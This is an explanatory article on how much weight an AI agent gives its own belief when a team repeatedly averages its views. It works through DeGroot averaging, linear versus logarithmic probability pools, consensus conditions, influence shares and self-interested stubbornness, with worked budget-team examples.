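# How much weight an AI agent should give its own belief when a team averages its views

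## What it means for an agent to weight its own belief

Teams of software agents often have to turn several opinions into one, and repeated averaging is one of the oldest ways to do it. Each agent states a number, such as an estimate, a probability or a position on a goal, then replaces it with a weighted average of its own number and its teammates'. The team repeats this step until the numbers agree or nearly do. Whoever sets up the procedure chooses the weights, including the weight each agent puts on its own current belief. Researchers in opinion dynamics, the mathematical study of how views change inside groups, call this the agent's self-weight.

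### One round of averaging

Call the number that agent i holds before it hears from anyone its starting belief, x_i(0). In each round every agent hears its teammates and updates once, all at the same moment, by this rule:

x_i(t+1) = d_i x_i(t) + (1 − d_i) Σ_j c_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is the agent's belief after t rounds, and d_i is the weight it gives its own belief, from 0 to 1. The remainder, 1 − d_i, is the agent's openness, the share of its next belief that comes from teammates. The peer weights c_ij divide that share among the teammates. Each agent's peer weights add up to one and exclude the agent itself.

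For example, four agents must agree on what percentage of a project's budget to spend on testing. Agent 1 wants 80 per cent, agent 2 wants 40, agent 3 wants 30 and agent 4 wants 10. Each agent hears the other three and treats them alike, so every peer weight is one third. Each agent's own weight is 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for the average of its teammates' beliefs. Agent 1's teammates average 26.7, so its next belief is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 26.7 = 69.3 per cent.

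| Agent | Starting belief | Average of its teammates | After one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 26.7 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 43.3 | 32.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 18 |

It is often easier to think of the same arithmetic as moving each agent towards its teammates' average by a fraction of the gap equal to its openness. Agent 1 starts 53.3 points above its teammates' average and closes a fifth of that gap, or 10.7 points. Agent 2 is as open as the others but does not move, because its teammates' average equals its own belief. A second round gives beliefs of 61.5, 40, 34.6 and 23.9. The distance between the highest and lowest beliefs falls from 70 points at the start to 51.3 after the first round and 37.6 after the second.

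The team's mean stays at 40 throughout because each agent in this example receives as much total weight, including its own, as it gives out. When some agents give their own beliefs more weight than others give theirs, the mean usually moves, and the final view leans towards those agents.

### Where the rule came from

The rule began in social psychology, where John French proposed a version of it in 1956 to study social power, meaning a person's ability to move the opinion of a group. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces the history from there. In French's version, an agent adopts the plain mean of all the opinions it hears, including its own, so the number of opinions determines the weight it gives itself. An agent that hears three others gives its own opinion a weight of one quarter, and the budget team would reach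 40 in a single round.

French stated conditions for unanimity without proving them. The mathematician Frank Harary corrected and proved them in a chapter of Cartwright's *Studies in Social Power* (1959). The statistician Morris DeGroot published the general form, which allows any weights, in 1974, though *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) also credits Lehrer, who reached it independently. DeGroot was considering a panel of experts who each had their own probabilities for the outcomes of an experiment and needed a common set. An earlier proposal had defined the common set as the equilibrium of a betting game modelled on horse racing, which requires a substantial optimisation to compute. Averaging was far simpler. It also needed no chairman, because each expert could update from the few colleagues they trusted without knowing what the whole panel thought.

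Control theorists developed closely related averaging schemes, called consensus protocols, for groups of robots or sensors that must agree on a heading, a meeting point or a reading while each unit communicates only with its neighbours. In *Trust-based Multiagent Consensus For Weightings Aggregation*, Yun and Croitoru (2020) give an example with four traffic drones that watch a narrow roundabout and must agree on how to weigh conflicting reports about three driverless cars. The two drones with a clear view from above put weights of 0.75 and 0.7 on their own opinions. The drone at ground level puts 0.5 on its own, and the one with an obstructed view puts only 0.1.

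### Why builders of AI teams use it

Most teams of language models vote rather than average, as *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (2025) observes of existing methods. Voting suits questions with a few fixed answers, but in a vote on the testing budget, each of the four proposals would get one vote.

When a team averages its views, its builder can set how much weight each agent gives its own belief. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran teams of seven language-model agents that judged whether claims checked by the fact-checking site Snopes were true. Each agent returned a true-or-false label and a confidence score. A formula outside the model then combined these with the neighbours' labels and scores, and a threshold turned the result back into a label. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how much each agent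 relied on itself. Han and colleagues favoured this approach because it makes the trade-off between self-reliance and conformity explicit, whereas in free conversation the trade-off depends on how the messages are worded.

Another attraction of averaging is that, if a team does it, the builder can predict the team's final opinion and how many rounds it will need to get there. Rounds cost money when every message is a call to a model. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested how far such predictions hold. They wrote the weights into the agents' instructions. "Self-confident" agents were to give 80 per cent of the weight to their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents 60 per cent, with the rest spread evenly over their neighbours.

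The theory's predictions depend on agents following the averaging formula, and only one of the two designs guarantees that they do. In Han and colleagues' teams, code pools the scores according to the formula. In Yazici and colleagues' teams, a language model reads an instruction about percentages and writes a new statement, so whether the result amounts to an average has to be tested. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) explains why it might not. A language model's state consists of written reasoning, a discrete answer and a confidence estimate that may be badly calibrated, and nothing guarantees that this combination behaves like a number in a linear equation.

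### Two meanings of "most heavily"

A designer who wants an agent to weight its own belief most heavily could mean either of two things, and they are far apart.

The weaker meaning is that the agent gives its own belief more weight than any single teammate's. In a team of four with equal peer weights, any own weight above one quarter achieves this. If the own weight is 0.3, each teammate gets 0.233, so the teammates together still supply 70 per cent of the agent's next belief. After one round at that setting, the budget team's beliefs are 42.7, 40, 39.3 and 38. Agent 1 started 40 points from the mean and moved 37 points towards it, even though it weighted itself more heavily than anyone else.

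The stronger meaning is that the agent counts for more than all its teammates together, which requires an own weight above one half in a team of any size. The threshold for the weaker meaning falls as the team grows, to one seventh in a team of seven with equal peer weights, and rises when the agent concentrates its openness on fewer teammates. If agent 1 gave nine tenths of its openness to agent 2, its own weight would have to exceed 0.47 to outweigh agent 2. An own weight above one half satisfies both meanings whatever the peer weights are, so the stronger meaning is the safer reading of "most heavily" when the specification is ambiguous.

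Published settings fall on both sides of one half, the weight at which an agent trusts itself as much as all its neighbours combined. Yazici and colleagues instruct even their "open-minded" agents to give their own beliefs 60 per cent of the weight. Yun and Croitoru's ground-level drone gives its own belief a weight of 0.5, which is more than it gives either of the two drones it heeds and equal to their sum.

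The value of Han and colleagues' dial is not an own weight in the sense of the rule above, because the agent's effective own weight also depends on how many neighbours it has. Their formula multiplies the agent's own judgement by the setting and *each* neighbour's judgement by one minus the setting, then divides by the total weight. At 0.75, the value they describe as self-reliant, an agent with six equally confident neighbours counts itself at 0.75 against a combined 1.5, so its effective own weight is one third. With two neighbours, it is 60 per cent. In the fully connected team, the dial would have to pass about 0.86 before an agent outweighed the others together. A builder who copies a self-weight from a published system should first check what that system divides by.

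### Current belief and starting belief

Own weight applies to the agent's current belief, which after the first round includes some of its teammates' views. Agent 1's 69.3, for example, contains 5.3 points from its teammates, and in round two the agent keeps 80 per cent of this mixture. Its starting belief accounts for 80 per cent of its view after one round and about 65 per cent after two (0.8 × 0.8, plus a little that returns through its teammates). If the rounds continue, that share falls to 25 per cent, the same as each teammate's, and a high own weight slows the fall but doesn't prevent it.

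An agent can also give weight to its starting belief by mixing a fixed share of what it thought before the discussion into every update, however far its current view has moved. *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* (2017) describes this attachment to an initial opinion as Friedkin and Johnsen's addition to the older model. It can prevent the team from ever agreeing, whereas the weight an agent puts on its current belief only delays agreement.

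The word "stubborn" can be confusing because writers use it both for weight on an agent's current belief and for attachment to its starting belief. Proskurnikov and Tempo reserve the word for an agent whose opinion never changes, which under the averaging rule means an own weight of exactly one. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, a stubborn individual may change its opinion considerably while still giving weight to its first opinion. The two meanings coincide only when an agent never changes its opinion, because its current belief is then the same as its starting one.

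### When averaging leads to agreement

Yazici and colleagues give the two standard conditions for consensus. Every agent must be able to influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent must keep some weight on its own belief. If the weights are fixed, these conditions are enough to bring all the beliefs to a single value.

The first condition rules out cases such as the budget team splitting into two pairs that ignore each other. If all four agents give their own beliefs the same weight, between 0 and 1, agents 1 and 2 settle on 60, agents 3 and 4 settle on 20, and the two pairs never agree, however many more rounds they run.

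The second condition prevents agents from swapping beliefs forever. If agents 1 and 4 listen only to each other and each fully adopts the other's view, their beliefs go from 80 and 10 to 10 and 80, then back again, without end. If agent 1 instead gives its own view a weight of one tenth, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth each round and they converge.

The second condition is stronger than necessary. In Proskurnikov and Tempo's account, influence just has to circulate without a fixed period. When two agents only swap views, the single loop of influence has length two, so the pattern repeats every second round. An agent that gives its own view some weight adds a loop of length one, which breaks the repetition. The fully connected team of four has loops of two and of three, which together also break it, so the team reaches agreement even when every own weight is zero. One round takes its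 views from 80, 40, 30 and 10 to 26.7, 40, 43.3 and 50, so the agent that wanted the most testing now wants the least.

The first condition can also be relaxed. One agent, or one tightly linked aperiodic group, only has to influence everyone else, directly or through others. In Yun and Croitoru's example, none of the other drones gives any weight to the one with the obstructed view. The four still converge, but that drone's opinion does not affect the result.

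Under these conditions, as Proskurnikov and Tempo point out, whether the rule converges depends on who gives some weight to whom, not on how much. With an own weight of 0.99, the team converges very slowly (agent 1 would move from 80 to 79.5 in the first round), but it still agrees in the end.

An agent with an own weight of exactly one never changes its belief. If only agent 1 has this weight, the others gradually move towards its belief and the whole team ends at 80. If agents 1 and 4 both have it, they stay at 80 and 10, agents 2 and 3 settle at 45, halfway between them, and the team never reaches consensus.

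### Why the answer stays inside the starting range

However the weights are set, no belief on the budget team can rise above 80 or fall below 10, because an average cannot be higher than the largest number in it or lower than the smallest. This holds in every round, so the highest belief never rises from one round to the next and the lowest never falls.

A team that averages its views cannot reach a position more extreme than any member held at the outset. For a designer, this is partly a safeguard, but it is also a limit. If a project needed 90 per cent of its budget for testing and every agent started with a lower figure, no choice of own weights would bring the team to 90 per cent, even if each agent had found a different reason to raise its figure.

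A weighted average with non-negative weights always stays within the range of the opinions being averaged, but a language model's revised opinion may not. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, gave eight models a prior position on a factual claim and a peer's position, and read each revised position from the probabilities the model assigned to a two-digit answer. In some of the 73,080 exchanges, the revised position fell outside the range of the two opinions, and in some the model moved away from its peer, which no set of non-negative weights can reproduce. The exchanges also did not preserve the mean. The models had at most nine billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how often a frontier model would do the same. It does show that instructing a model to average does not ensure that it will, so a builder who needs the range guarantee should have code compute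 the update.

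## Choosing what to pool and which average to use

Forecasts and demands can be averaged with the same arithmetic, but what a weight can achieve depends on what the numbers represent. A designer therefore has to decide what the agents' numbers represent before giving any agent a weight. If they are probabilities, the designer also has to choose between two kinds of average. An agent that gives its own belief a weight of 0.8 can keep its preferred plan under one and lose it immediately under the other.

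### Estimates, probabilities and goals

An estimate can be checked against a true value. Suppose the budget team's four figures are estimates of how much of the budget testing will use, and testing ends up using 35 per cent. An equal average of the starting figures is 40, which is 5 points too high. If agent 1's figure had counted for half of the final answer and the others for a sixth each, the team would have settled on 53.3, which is 18.3 points too high. Equal weights were more accurate on this project, and over many projects a designer can learn which agents should get more weight.

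Probabilities work in nearly the same way. A single forecast of 70 per cent is rarely plainly wrong, but a designer can score a long run of forecasts because each event either happens or doesn't.

A goal has no true value to compare it with. If the four figures are what each agent *wants* to spend, no later event can show that 40 was right and 53.3 was wrong. Giving agent 1 half of the weight moves the result 13.3 points closer to its goal and 13.3 points further from everyone else's. Since there is no error to correct, weights on goals only divide power among the agents.

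In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) distinguish epistemic and procedural grounds for a collective opinion. On epistemic grounds, the opinion should track the truth, so more competent members should get more weight. On procedural grounds, it should represent the members fairly, which may require equal weights even when some members know more. Dietrich and List discuss factual opinions, to which both grounds apply, but only the procedural ground applies to a pure goal.

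They also ask whether members adopt the collective opinion as their own or use it only when acting for the group. Repeated averaging makes members adopt it as their own. If a team needs only a joint decision, its agents can keep their goals and pool copies of them once, so they don't need own weights to protect those goals.

Many stated goals depend partly on estimates. Agent 1 may want 80 per cent because it expects many defects, and agent 4 may want 10 because it expects few. The team can pool its defect forecasts first and then see how much disagreement about the budget is left.

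### The linear and logarithmic pools

For single figures such as budget shares, a weighted average is the natural choice. The choice of average arises when each agent spreads probability over several outcomes. All the agents must then rate the same list of outcomes, which language models do not do if they answer freely. *CUSP* (2026) describes a method for models that answer questions about images. It groups the models' free-form answers by meaning, then averages the probabilities for each group with equal weights. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses the same kind of average after agents debate, because this average, unlike a majority vote, preserves the difference between an agent that is 60 per cent sure and one that is 99 per cent sure.

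Both methods use the linear pool, which applies the averaging rule to each outcome separately. If p_i(o) is the probability that agent i gives to outcome o, its next probability is

p_i′(o) = d_i p_i(o) + (1 − d_i) Σ_j c_ij p_j(o)

The logarithmic pool uses the same weights as exponents and multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them:

p_i′(o) = (1/Z_i) × p_i(o)^(d_i) × Π_j p_j(o)^((1 − d_i) c_ij)

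Z_i is the sum of these products over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. In both formulas, d_i is the agent's own weight. Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues (2022) include this weight in both rules and call it self-reliance in *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference*.

The logarithmic pool is also a weighted average, but on a different scale. For a yes-or-no question, it averages the agents' log-odds, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) explain in *Every pooling rule has its world*. An agent's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of yes to its probability of no. The conditions for reaching agreement therefore carry over to the logarithmic pool, as long as no agent gives any outcome zero probability.

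### The same own weight under each rule

Suppose agents 1 and 4 must choose between full, partial and minimal testing. Each gives the three plans ratings that add up to one. Agent 1 strongly favours full testing, agent 4 strongly favours minimal testing, and both find partial testing acceptable. Agent 1 gives its own view a weight of 0.8 and hears only from agent 4.

| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 4 | Agent 1 after a linear pool | Agent 1 after a logarithmic pool |
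| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full testing | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.482 | 0.39 |
| Partial testing | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.390 | 0.58 |
| Minimal testing | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.128 | 0.03 |

The linear result for full testing is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.482. For the logarithmic pool, the product for full testing is 0.60^0.8 × 0.01^0.2 = 0.265, and the products for partial and minimal testing are 0.390 and 0.023. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.677, gives the last column.

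Agent 1 still ranks full testing first under the linear pool, but it switches to partial testing after a single round under the logarithmic pool, even though it gave its own view four times as much weight as agent 4's. To keep full testing first after one round, agent 1 needs to give its own view a weight above 0.64 under the linear pool and above about 0.895 under the logarithmic pool.

The difference comes from how each rule handles agent 4's rating of 0.01. In a linear pool, teammates can move an agent's rating of any plan by no more than that agent's openness, which here is 20 points. A logarithmic pool has no such limit, because each tenfold cut in agent 4's rating of full testing divides that plan's product by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, however low the rating already is. If agent 4 had rated full testing at 0.10 and minimal testing at 0.51, agent 1 would still have rated full testing above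 minimal testing under the logarithmic pool, by 0.50 to 0.47. Under the linear pool, the same change would have raised agent 1's rating of full testing only from 0.482 to 0.500.

The linear pool's protection doesn't last if the agents keep exchanging views. If agent 4 also has an own weight of 0.8, partial testing becomes agent 1's top-rated plan in the third round, and both agents' ratings end at 0.305, 0.39 and 0.305. Under the logarithmic pool, they end at 0.14, 0.72 and 0.14. Both rules eventually put partial testing, the middle plan, first whether or not it is a good plan, but the logarithmic pool does so sooner and by a much wider margin.

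The logarithmic pool protects agent 1's objection to minimal testing. Agent 1 rated that plan at 0.01, and one round raises the rating to 0.128 under the linear pool but only to about 0.03 under the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool is better for an agent whose job is to prevent something, such as a safety reviewer, while the linear pool is better for one whose job is to hold on to something it favours.

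### Near-vetoes

A rating of exactly zero turns the near-veto into a complete veto. Kayaalp and colleagues point out that a logarithmic pool keeps only the outcomes to which every agent gives some probability, whereas a linear pool keeps any outcome to which at least one agent does. Under a logarithmic pool, an agent that gives its own belief a weight of 0.99 still loses its preferred plan if a teammate rates that plan zero. If every outcome gets a zero from at least one agent, the logarithmic pool gives no result, which is why Dietrich and List define it only for agents that rule nothing out.

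A logarithmic pool gives a faulty or hostile agent a lot of power, so the linear pool can be more robust against attack, as Kayaalp and colleagues note. Honest language models with badly calibrated confidence can also distort a logarithmic pool. The difference between a stated 1 per cent and a stated 0.1 per cent may mean very little, but the pool gives it as much effect as the difference between 10 per cent and 1 per cent.

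A builder can set a minimum for every stated probability, but the choice of minimum then affects the result. In the testing example, if both agents' ratings of partial testing stay the same, agent 1 keeps full testing ahead only if agent 4 rates full testing at 0.07 or more, so a minimum of 0.05 would be too low.

### How the list of options and the timing of evidence affect the result

Under a linear pool, the team's probability for an outcome depends only on the probabilities the agents gave it. Dietrich and List call this eventwise independence. They credit Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) with showing that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules with this property that also leave a unanimous opinion unchanged.

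The logarithmic pool lacks the property because it rescales all the outcomes together. Suppose someone splits partial testing into an automated version and a manual one. Agent 1 rates them 0.38 and 0.01, agent 4 rates them 0.01 and 0.38, and their other ratings stay the same. Agent 1's linear result for full testing is still 0.482, but its logarithmic result rises from 0.39 to 0.54, so full testing ranks first again. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence a logarithmic pool without changing anyone's opinion of the original three plans.

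Eventwise independence also requires an agent to use the same own weight for every outcome of a question. If agent 1 used 0.9 for full testing and 0.5 for the other two plans, its new linear ratings would add up to 1.24 instead of 1. A designer who wants an agent to rely on itself only within its specialism therefore has to vary the agent's own weight between questions.

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, which Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity. If all the agents receive the same new evidence, the result is the same whether they update on it before or after pooling. For example, suppose the ratings are probabilities that each plan will prove the cheapest, and both agents read a defect report that is twice as likely to appear if full testing is the cheapest plan as if it isn't. With the linear pool, agent 1 gives full testing 0.65 if it reads the report after pooling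 and 0.60 if both agents read it before. With the logarithmic pool, it gives full testing 0.56 either way.

The exponents in a logarithmic pool add up to one, so if both agents multiply their probability for an outcome by 2, the pool also multiplies it by 2^0.8 × 2^0.2 = 2. Dietrich and List warn that when a rule lacks this property, someone could influence the result by choosing when to disclose information. That matters for software agents if a tool returns a document during a discussion.

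### What evidence the agents hold

Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) conclude in their survey of the field, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, that no pooling rule is best for every purpose. The right choice depends a lot on whether the agents have seen the same evidence.

Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool when all the agents have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If each agent has separate evidence, neither average is adequate. Suppose two agents start from even odds and each reaches 90 per cent on evidence the other has not seen. Any average of their views is 90 per cent, but their combined evidence is stronger than either agent's alone. Multiplying their odds of 9 to 1 gives 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent. According to Tammet and colleagues, this calculation requires that the agents' probabilities are well calibrated, that the agents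 share a starting probability, and that their observations are independent given the true answer.

When agents multiply their odds, they don't give their own beliefs a weight in the usual sense, because every agent's log-odds count in full. Multiplication also suits only a single exchange, because if the same two agents multiplied their odds again in the next round, they would reach 99.98 per cent without having learned anything new. In a discussion over several rounds, it is safer for the agents to share the evidence first and then average their interpretations.

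Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one. Tammet and colleagues describe a case in which it gives exactly the right probability. In that case, one of several alternative readings applies, nobody knows which, and each agent's probability is correct under its own reading. Two agents that interpret an ambiguous specification differently are in roughly this position. A weight of 0.8 on an agent's own belief then means an 80 per cent chance that its reading is the right one.

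A wrong choice of rule may not show up in testing. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, Tammet and colleagues calculate 0.55 from the equal linear average, 0.57 from the equal logarithmic pool and 0.63 from multiplication. All three lead to the answer "yes", so a benchmark that scores only yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish the rules. The difference matters when the team acts on the probability itself, for example by escalating to a person whenever it is below 0.6.

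Kayaalp and colleagues studied agents that receive new private observations in every round, update on them and then pool their beliefs. They proved that agents learn the truth exponentially fast under both linear and logarithmic pooling, and that in well-connected networks logarithmic pooling is faster unless all the agents observe exactly the same data. In one version, each agent pools its own updated belief with its neighbours' beliefs from the previous round. An agent's new observation then enters the pool only through the weight the agent gives its own belief, so under linear pooling every agent needs to give itself a positive weight for the team to learn the truth.

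### Pools from which every agent gains

When the numbers express goals, a designer may want to know whether pooling can leave every agent better off. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) studies this question within a single neural network, modeled as a coalition of smaller agents. Its theorems concern probability distributions in general, so they also apply to a team of separate agents.

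In their model, an agent's probabilities express its goals as well as its predictions. A hungry agent, for instance, gives more probability to outcomes in which it gets food. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, a choice that Lee and colleagues base on the way language models learn, since training rewards a high log-probability for the observed text. If P is the pooled distribution, agent i's gain from joining the pool is

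Δ_i = Σ_o [P(o) − p_i(o)] ln p_i(o)

The agent gains when the pool moves probability towards outcomes that the agent already rated highly. If a team keeps averaging until its members agree, P is the final consensus, and each agent's weight in the pool is its share in that consensus.

With only two outcomes, the formula reduces to (x − x_i) ln[x_i/(1 − x_i)], where x_i is the agent's probability for one of the outcomes and x is the pool's. An agent above one half gains only if the pool's probability is higher than its own, and an agent below one half only if it is lower. The pool always lies between the two agents, so at most one of them can gain. If they start at 0.6 and 0.9, an equal logarithmic pool gives 0.79, so the agent at 0.6 gains and the agent at 0.9 loses. If they start on opposite sides of one half, at 0.3 and 0.8, the pool is 0.57 and both lose.

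Lee and colleagues prove this result for two agents, and the reasoning extends to a team of any size. The agent whose probability is furthest from one half loses, because the pool is always less extreme than that probability. This holds whenever the pool lies inside the range of the agents' probabilities, so it also holds for linear pools with two outcomes.

With three outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit everyone. In Lee and colleagues' construction, the agents share a favourite outcome, but each has a different second possibility that the others consider almost impossible. For example, two agents might hold (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.100). A logarithmic pool with equal weights gives about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011). Because each agent gives the other's second possibility a probability near zero, the pool removes most of that probability and moves it to the outcome both prefer.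 Both agents gain about 0.13.

The theorem covers any number of agents and any set of three or more outcomes, but the construction in its proof uses one more outcome than there are agents, so a team of four would need five outcomes. The claim still holds for four agents with three outcomes, because duplicating both agents in the example and giving all four equal weights produces the same pool, and all four gain.

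Linear pools can never do this, however many outcomes there are. Lee and colleagues prove this using entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. A mixture of different distributions always has more entropy than its members on average. The weighted sum of the agents' gains equals their average entropy minus the pool's entropy, minus a further term that is never negative. The sum is therefore negative, so at least one agent must lose. Lee and colleagues compare the linear pool to picking one agent at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and letting it decide alone.

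With more than two outcomes, it is possible for every agent to gain from pooling, but not guaranteed. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some groups, no set of positive weights lets every member gain from a logarithmic pool. Agents 1 and 4 in the testing example are such a group. Any weight on agent 4 moves probability from the plans agent 1 rates highly to those it rates low, and any weight on agent 1 does the same to agent 4, so both lose whatever the weights are.

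Whether own weight has protected a goal also depends on the designer's measure of protection. After one round at an own weight of 0.8, agent 1's loss on Lee and colleagues' measure is 0.18 under the logarithmic pool and 0.48 under the linear pool, although only the linear pool kept full testing in first place. The linear pool's loss is high because it raised minimal testing from 0.01 to 0.128, which the measure penalises heavily. A designer would choose the linear pool here to preserve the agent's top-ranked plan, or the logarithmic pool if it matters more to keep the probability low for plans the agent had almost ruled out.

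## Setting own weights and seeing whose view prevails

The own weights help determine whose starting belief counts most in the final agreement. An agent's influence share, π_i, is the weight of its starting belief, x_i(0), in the consensus. The shares add up to one, and the team converges to Σ_i π_i x_i(0). Under a logarithmic pool, the same shares become the exponents. A designer can calculate them before the agents exchange any messages.

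### Deriving the influence share

The first step is to collect all the weights in a matrix W, in which row i lists the weights that agent i applies to each member of the team:

W = D + (I − D)C

D has the own weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and C contains the peer weights. If agent 1 has an own weight of 0.9 and weights its three teammates equally, its row in W is 0.9, 0.033, 0.033 and 0.033.

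A team that has finished its first round is still heading for the same consensus as before. Applying the shares to the beliefs after one round must therefore give the same total as applying them to the starting beliefs, whatever those beliefs were. This is only possible if every agent's share satisfies

π_j = d_j π_j + Σ_i π_i (1 − d_i) c_ij

The first term is the influence agent j retains by keeping part of its own belief. The sum is the influence it gains through teammates who adopt part of that belief. Moving the first term to the left gives

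(1 − d_j) π_j = Σ_i (1 − d_i) π_i c_ij

Both sides now contain the same product, an agent's share times its openness. If q_i stands for that product, the equation becomes q_j = Σ_i q_i c_ij, which contains no own weights at all. When every agent can influence every other, directly or through others, exactly one set of numbers that add up to one solves it. Agent i's number in that set, c_i, is its standing in the peer weights alone. Dividing each standing by the agent's openness and rescaling gives the influence share:

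π_i = [c_i / (1 − d_i)] / Σ_k [c_k / (1 − d_k)]

In *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025) prove this formula for any own weights below one. *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* gives the same formula and credits it to the paper that introduced the DeGroot-Friedkin model. That model describes how influence shifts over a series of discussions.

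An agent has high standing when teammates with high standing give it large peer weights. In the budget team, where every peer weight is one third, each agent's standing is one quarter. In Yun and Croitoru's traffic example, the three drones that give weight to one another have standings of 41, 32 and 27 per cent. The drones with higher standing also have higher own weights (0.75, 0.7 and 0.5), which widens the gap to influence shares of 50, 33 and 17 per cent. The drone that the others ignore has a standing of zero, so it would have no influence at any own weight below one.

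### What a less open agent gains

If all the agents have the same own weight, the factor 1/(1 − d_i) is the same for everyone and cancels. The budget team therefore ends at 40 whether every own weight is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Raising all the own weights together changes how long the team takes to agree, but not the result.

If the own weights differ, the less open agents gain influence. Suppose agent 1 has an own weight of 0.9 and its three teammates each have 0.6, so agent 1's openness is 0.1 and each teammate's is 0.4. Dividing equal standings by openness gives a ratio of 10 to 2.5 to 2.5 to 2.5. Agent 1's influence share is therefore 57 per cent, and each teammate's is 14 per cent. The consensus moves from 40 to 57.1.

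The shift begins in the first round, when the beliefs become 74.7, 40, 35.3 and 26. Their plain mean rises from 40 to 44, but their mean weighted by the influence shares stays at 57.1, as the derivation requires.

The next table keeps the teammates at 0.6 and varies only agent 1's own weight.

| Agent 1's own weight | Agent 1's influence share | Budget consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 16% | 35.2 |
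| 0.6 | 25% | 40.0 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 48.0 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 57.1 |
| 0.95 | 73% | 65.5 |
| 0.99 | 93% | 76.3 |

Influence depends on the ratio between the agents' openness, so small differences between high own weights matter a lot. Raising agent 1's own weight from 0.6 to 0.8 halves its openness, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. Rounding an own weight of 0.94 to 0.9 would cut agent 1's share of influence from 69 to 57 per cent.

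A designer can also use the formula in reverse, setting each agent's openness in proportion to its standing divided by its intended share of influence. To give agent 1 a share of 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each, agent 1 must be half as open as its teammates. Own weights of 0.8 for agent 1 and 0.6 for the others achieve this, as do 0.9 and 0.8.

An agent with more than half of the influence can dictate some decisions. Yun and Croitoru's drones divide their support among several options, and the team adopts the option with the most support after pooling. Such an agent can make any option win by putting all its support on it. In a fully connected team of four with equal peer weights, an agent has more than half of the influence when it gives others' views less than a third of the weight that each teammate does. If its teammates have own weights of 0.6, its own weight must exceed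 0.867.

### Why self-interested agents close themselves off

When agent 1 raises its own weight, its teammates' shares all shrink by the same proportion. The consensus therefore moves directly away from the teammates' weighted average and towards agent 1's starting belief. An agent that cares only about bringing the final figure closer to its goal gains from every increase in its own weight, for any own weights below one that its teammates choose.

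Its teammates have the same incentive. After agent 1 raises its own weight to 0.9 and the consensus reaches 57.1, agent 4, which proposes only 10 per cent for testing, can raise its own weight to 0.9 as well. Agents 1 and 4 then have 40 per cent of the influence each, and the consensus falls to 43. If agents 2 and 3 do the same, every share returns to 25 per cent and the consensus to 40. No agent has gained influence, and the team needs many more rounds to agree.

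The race has no natural stopping point below one, since an agent can always gain a little by going from 0.99 to 0.995. If two agents with different goals both give their own beliefs a weight of one, the team never agrees. *Link updating strategies influence consensus decisions* reports a similar pattern in simulations of a different model, where two camps prefer opposite outcomes. Making one camp more stubborn shifted the result in its favor, but when both camps were highly stubborn, they never reached consensus.

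Control theorists analyse this kind of contest as a social power game, in which each agent chooses how stubborn to be to maximise its influence. *Quantifying leadership in climate negotiations* (Bernardo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) models climate conferences this way. In much of this work, agents choose their anchor weight (the weight on their starting belief) rather than their own weight, but the incentive is similar. *A social power game for the concatenated Friedkin-Johnsen model* (2022) finds that in a series of linked discussions, an agent gets the most influence by being as stubborn as possible in the early ones.

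Whether an agent has an incentive to give its own belief more weight depends on what it wants. Como and colleagues study agents that choose their weights to make their own final estimates as accurate as possible. If four equally accurate agents make independent errors, agent 1 raises the variance of the consensus by 55 per cent when it increases its weight on its own belief from 0.6 to 0.9. The consensus is also agent 1's final estimate, so an agent 1 that wants accuracy has no reason to make the move.

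Como and colleagues prove that such a team has stable sets of own weights in which no agent is completely closed. In all of these sets, every agent ends with the best estimate the team could have reached by cooperating directly. Agents that take turns adjusting their own weights reach one of these sets from any starting point. Some teams with equally accurate members also have worse stable sets, in which those members ignore the rest. Letting agents choose their own weights is therefore much safer when they are pooling estimates than when they are pooling goals.

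### What a shared cap does

A designer can limit the race by setting one cap on own weight for the whole team. If all the agents are self-interested, they all choose the cap, and because their own weights are then equal, the consensus depends only on their standings. The budget team ends at 40 whether the cap is 0.6 or 0.9, but it takes fewer rounds with the lower cap.

The level of the cap matters more when some agents don't compete. If agent 1's teammates stay at 0.3, a cap of 0.6 gives agent 1 37 per cent of the influence and produces a consensus of 46.3. A cap of 0.9 gives it 70 per cent and produces a consensus of 64. A minimum own weight would protect the more open agents by limiting how far their own weights can fall below agent 1's. Setting the minimum equal to the maximum removes agent 1's advantage, but it also forces every agent to use the same own weight.

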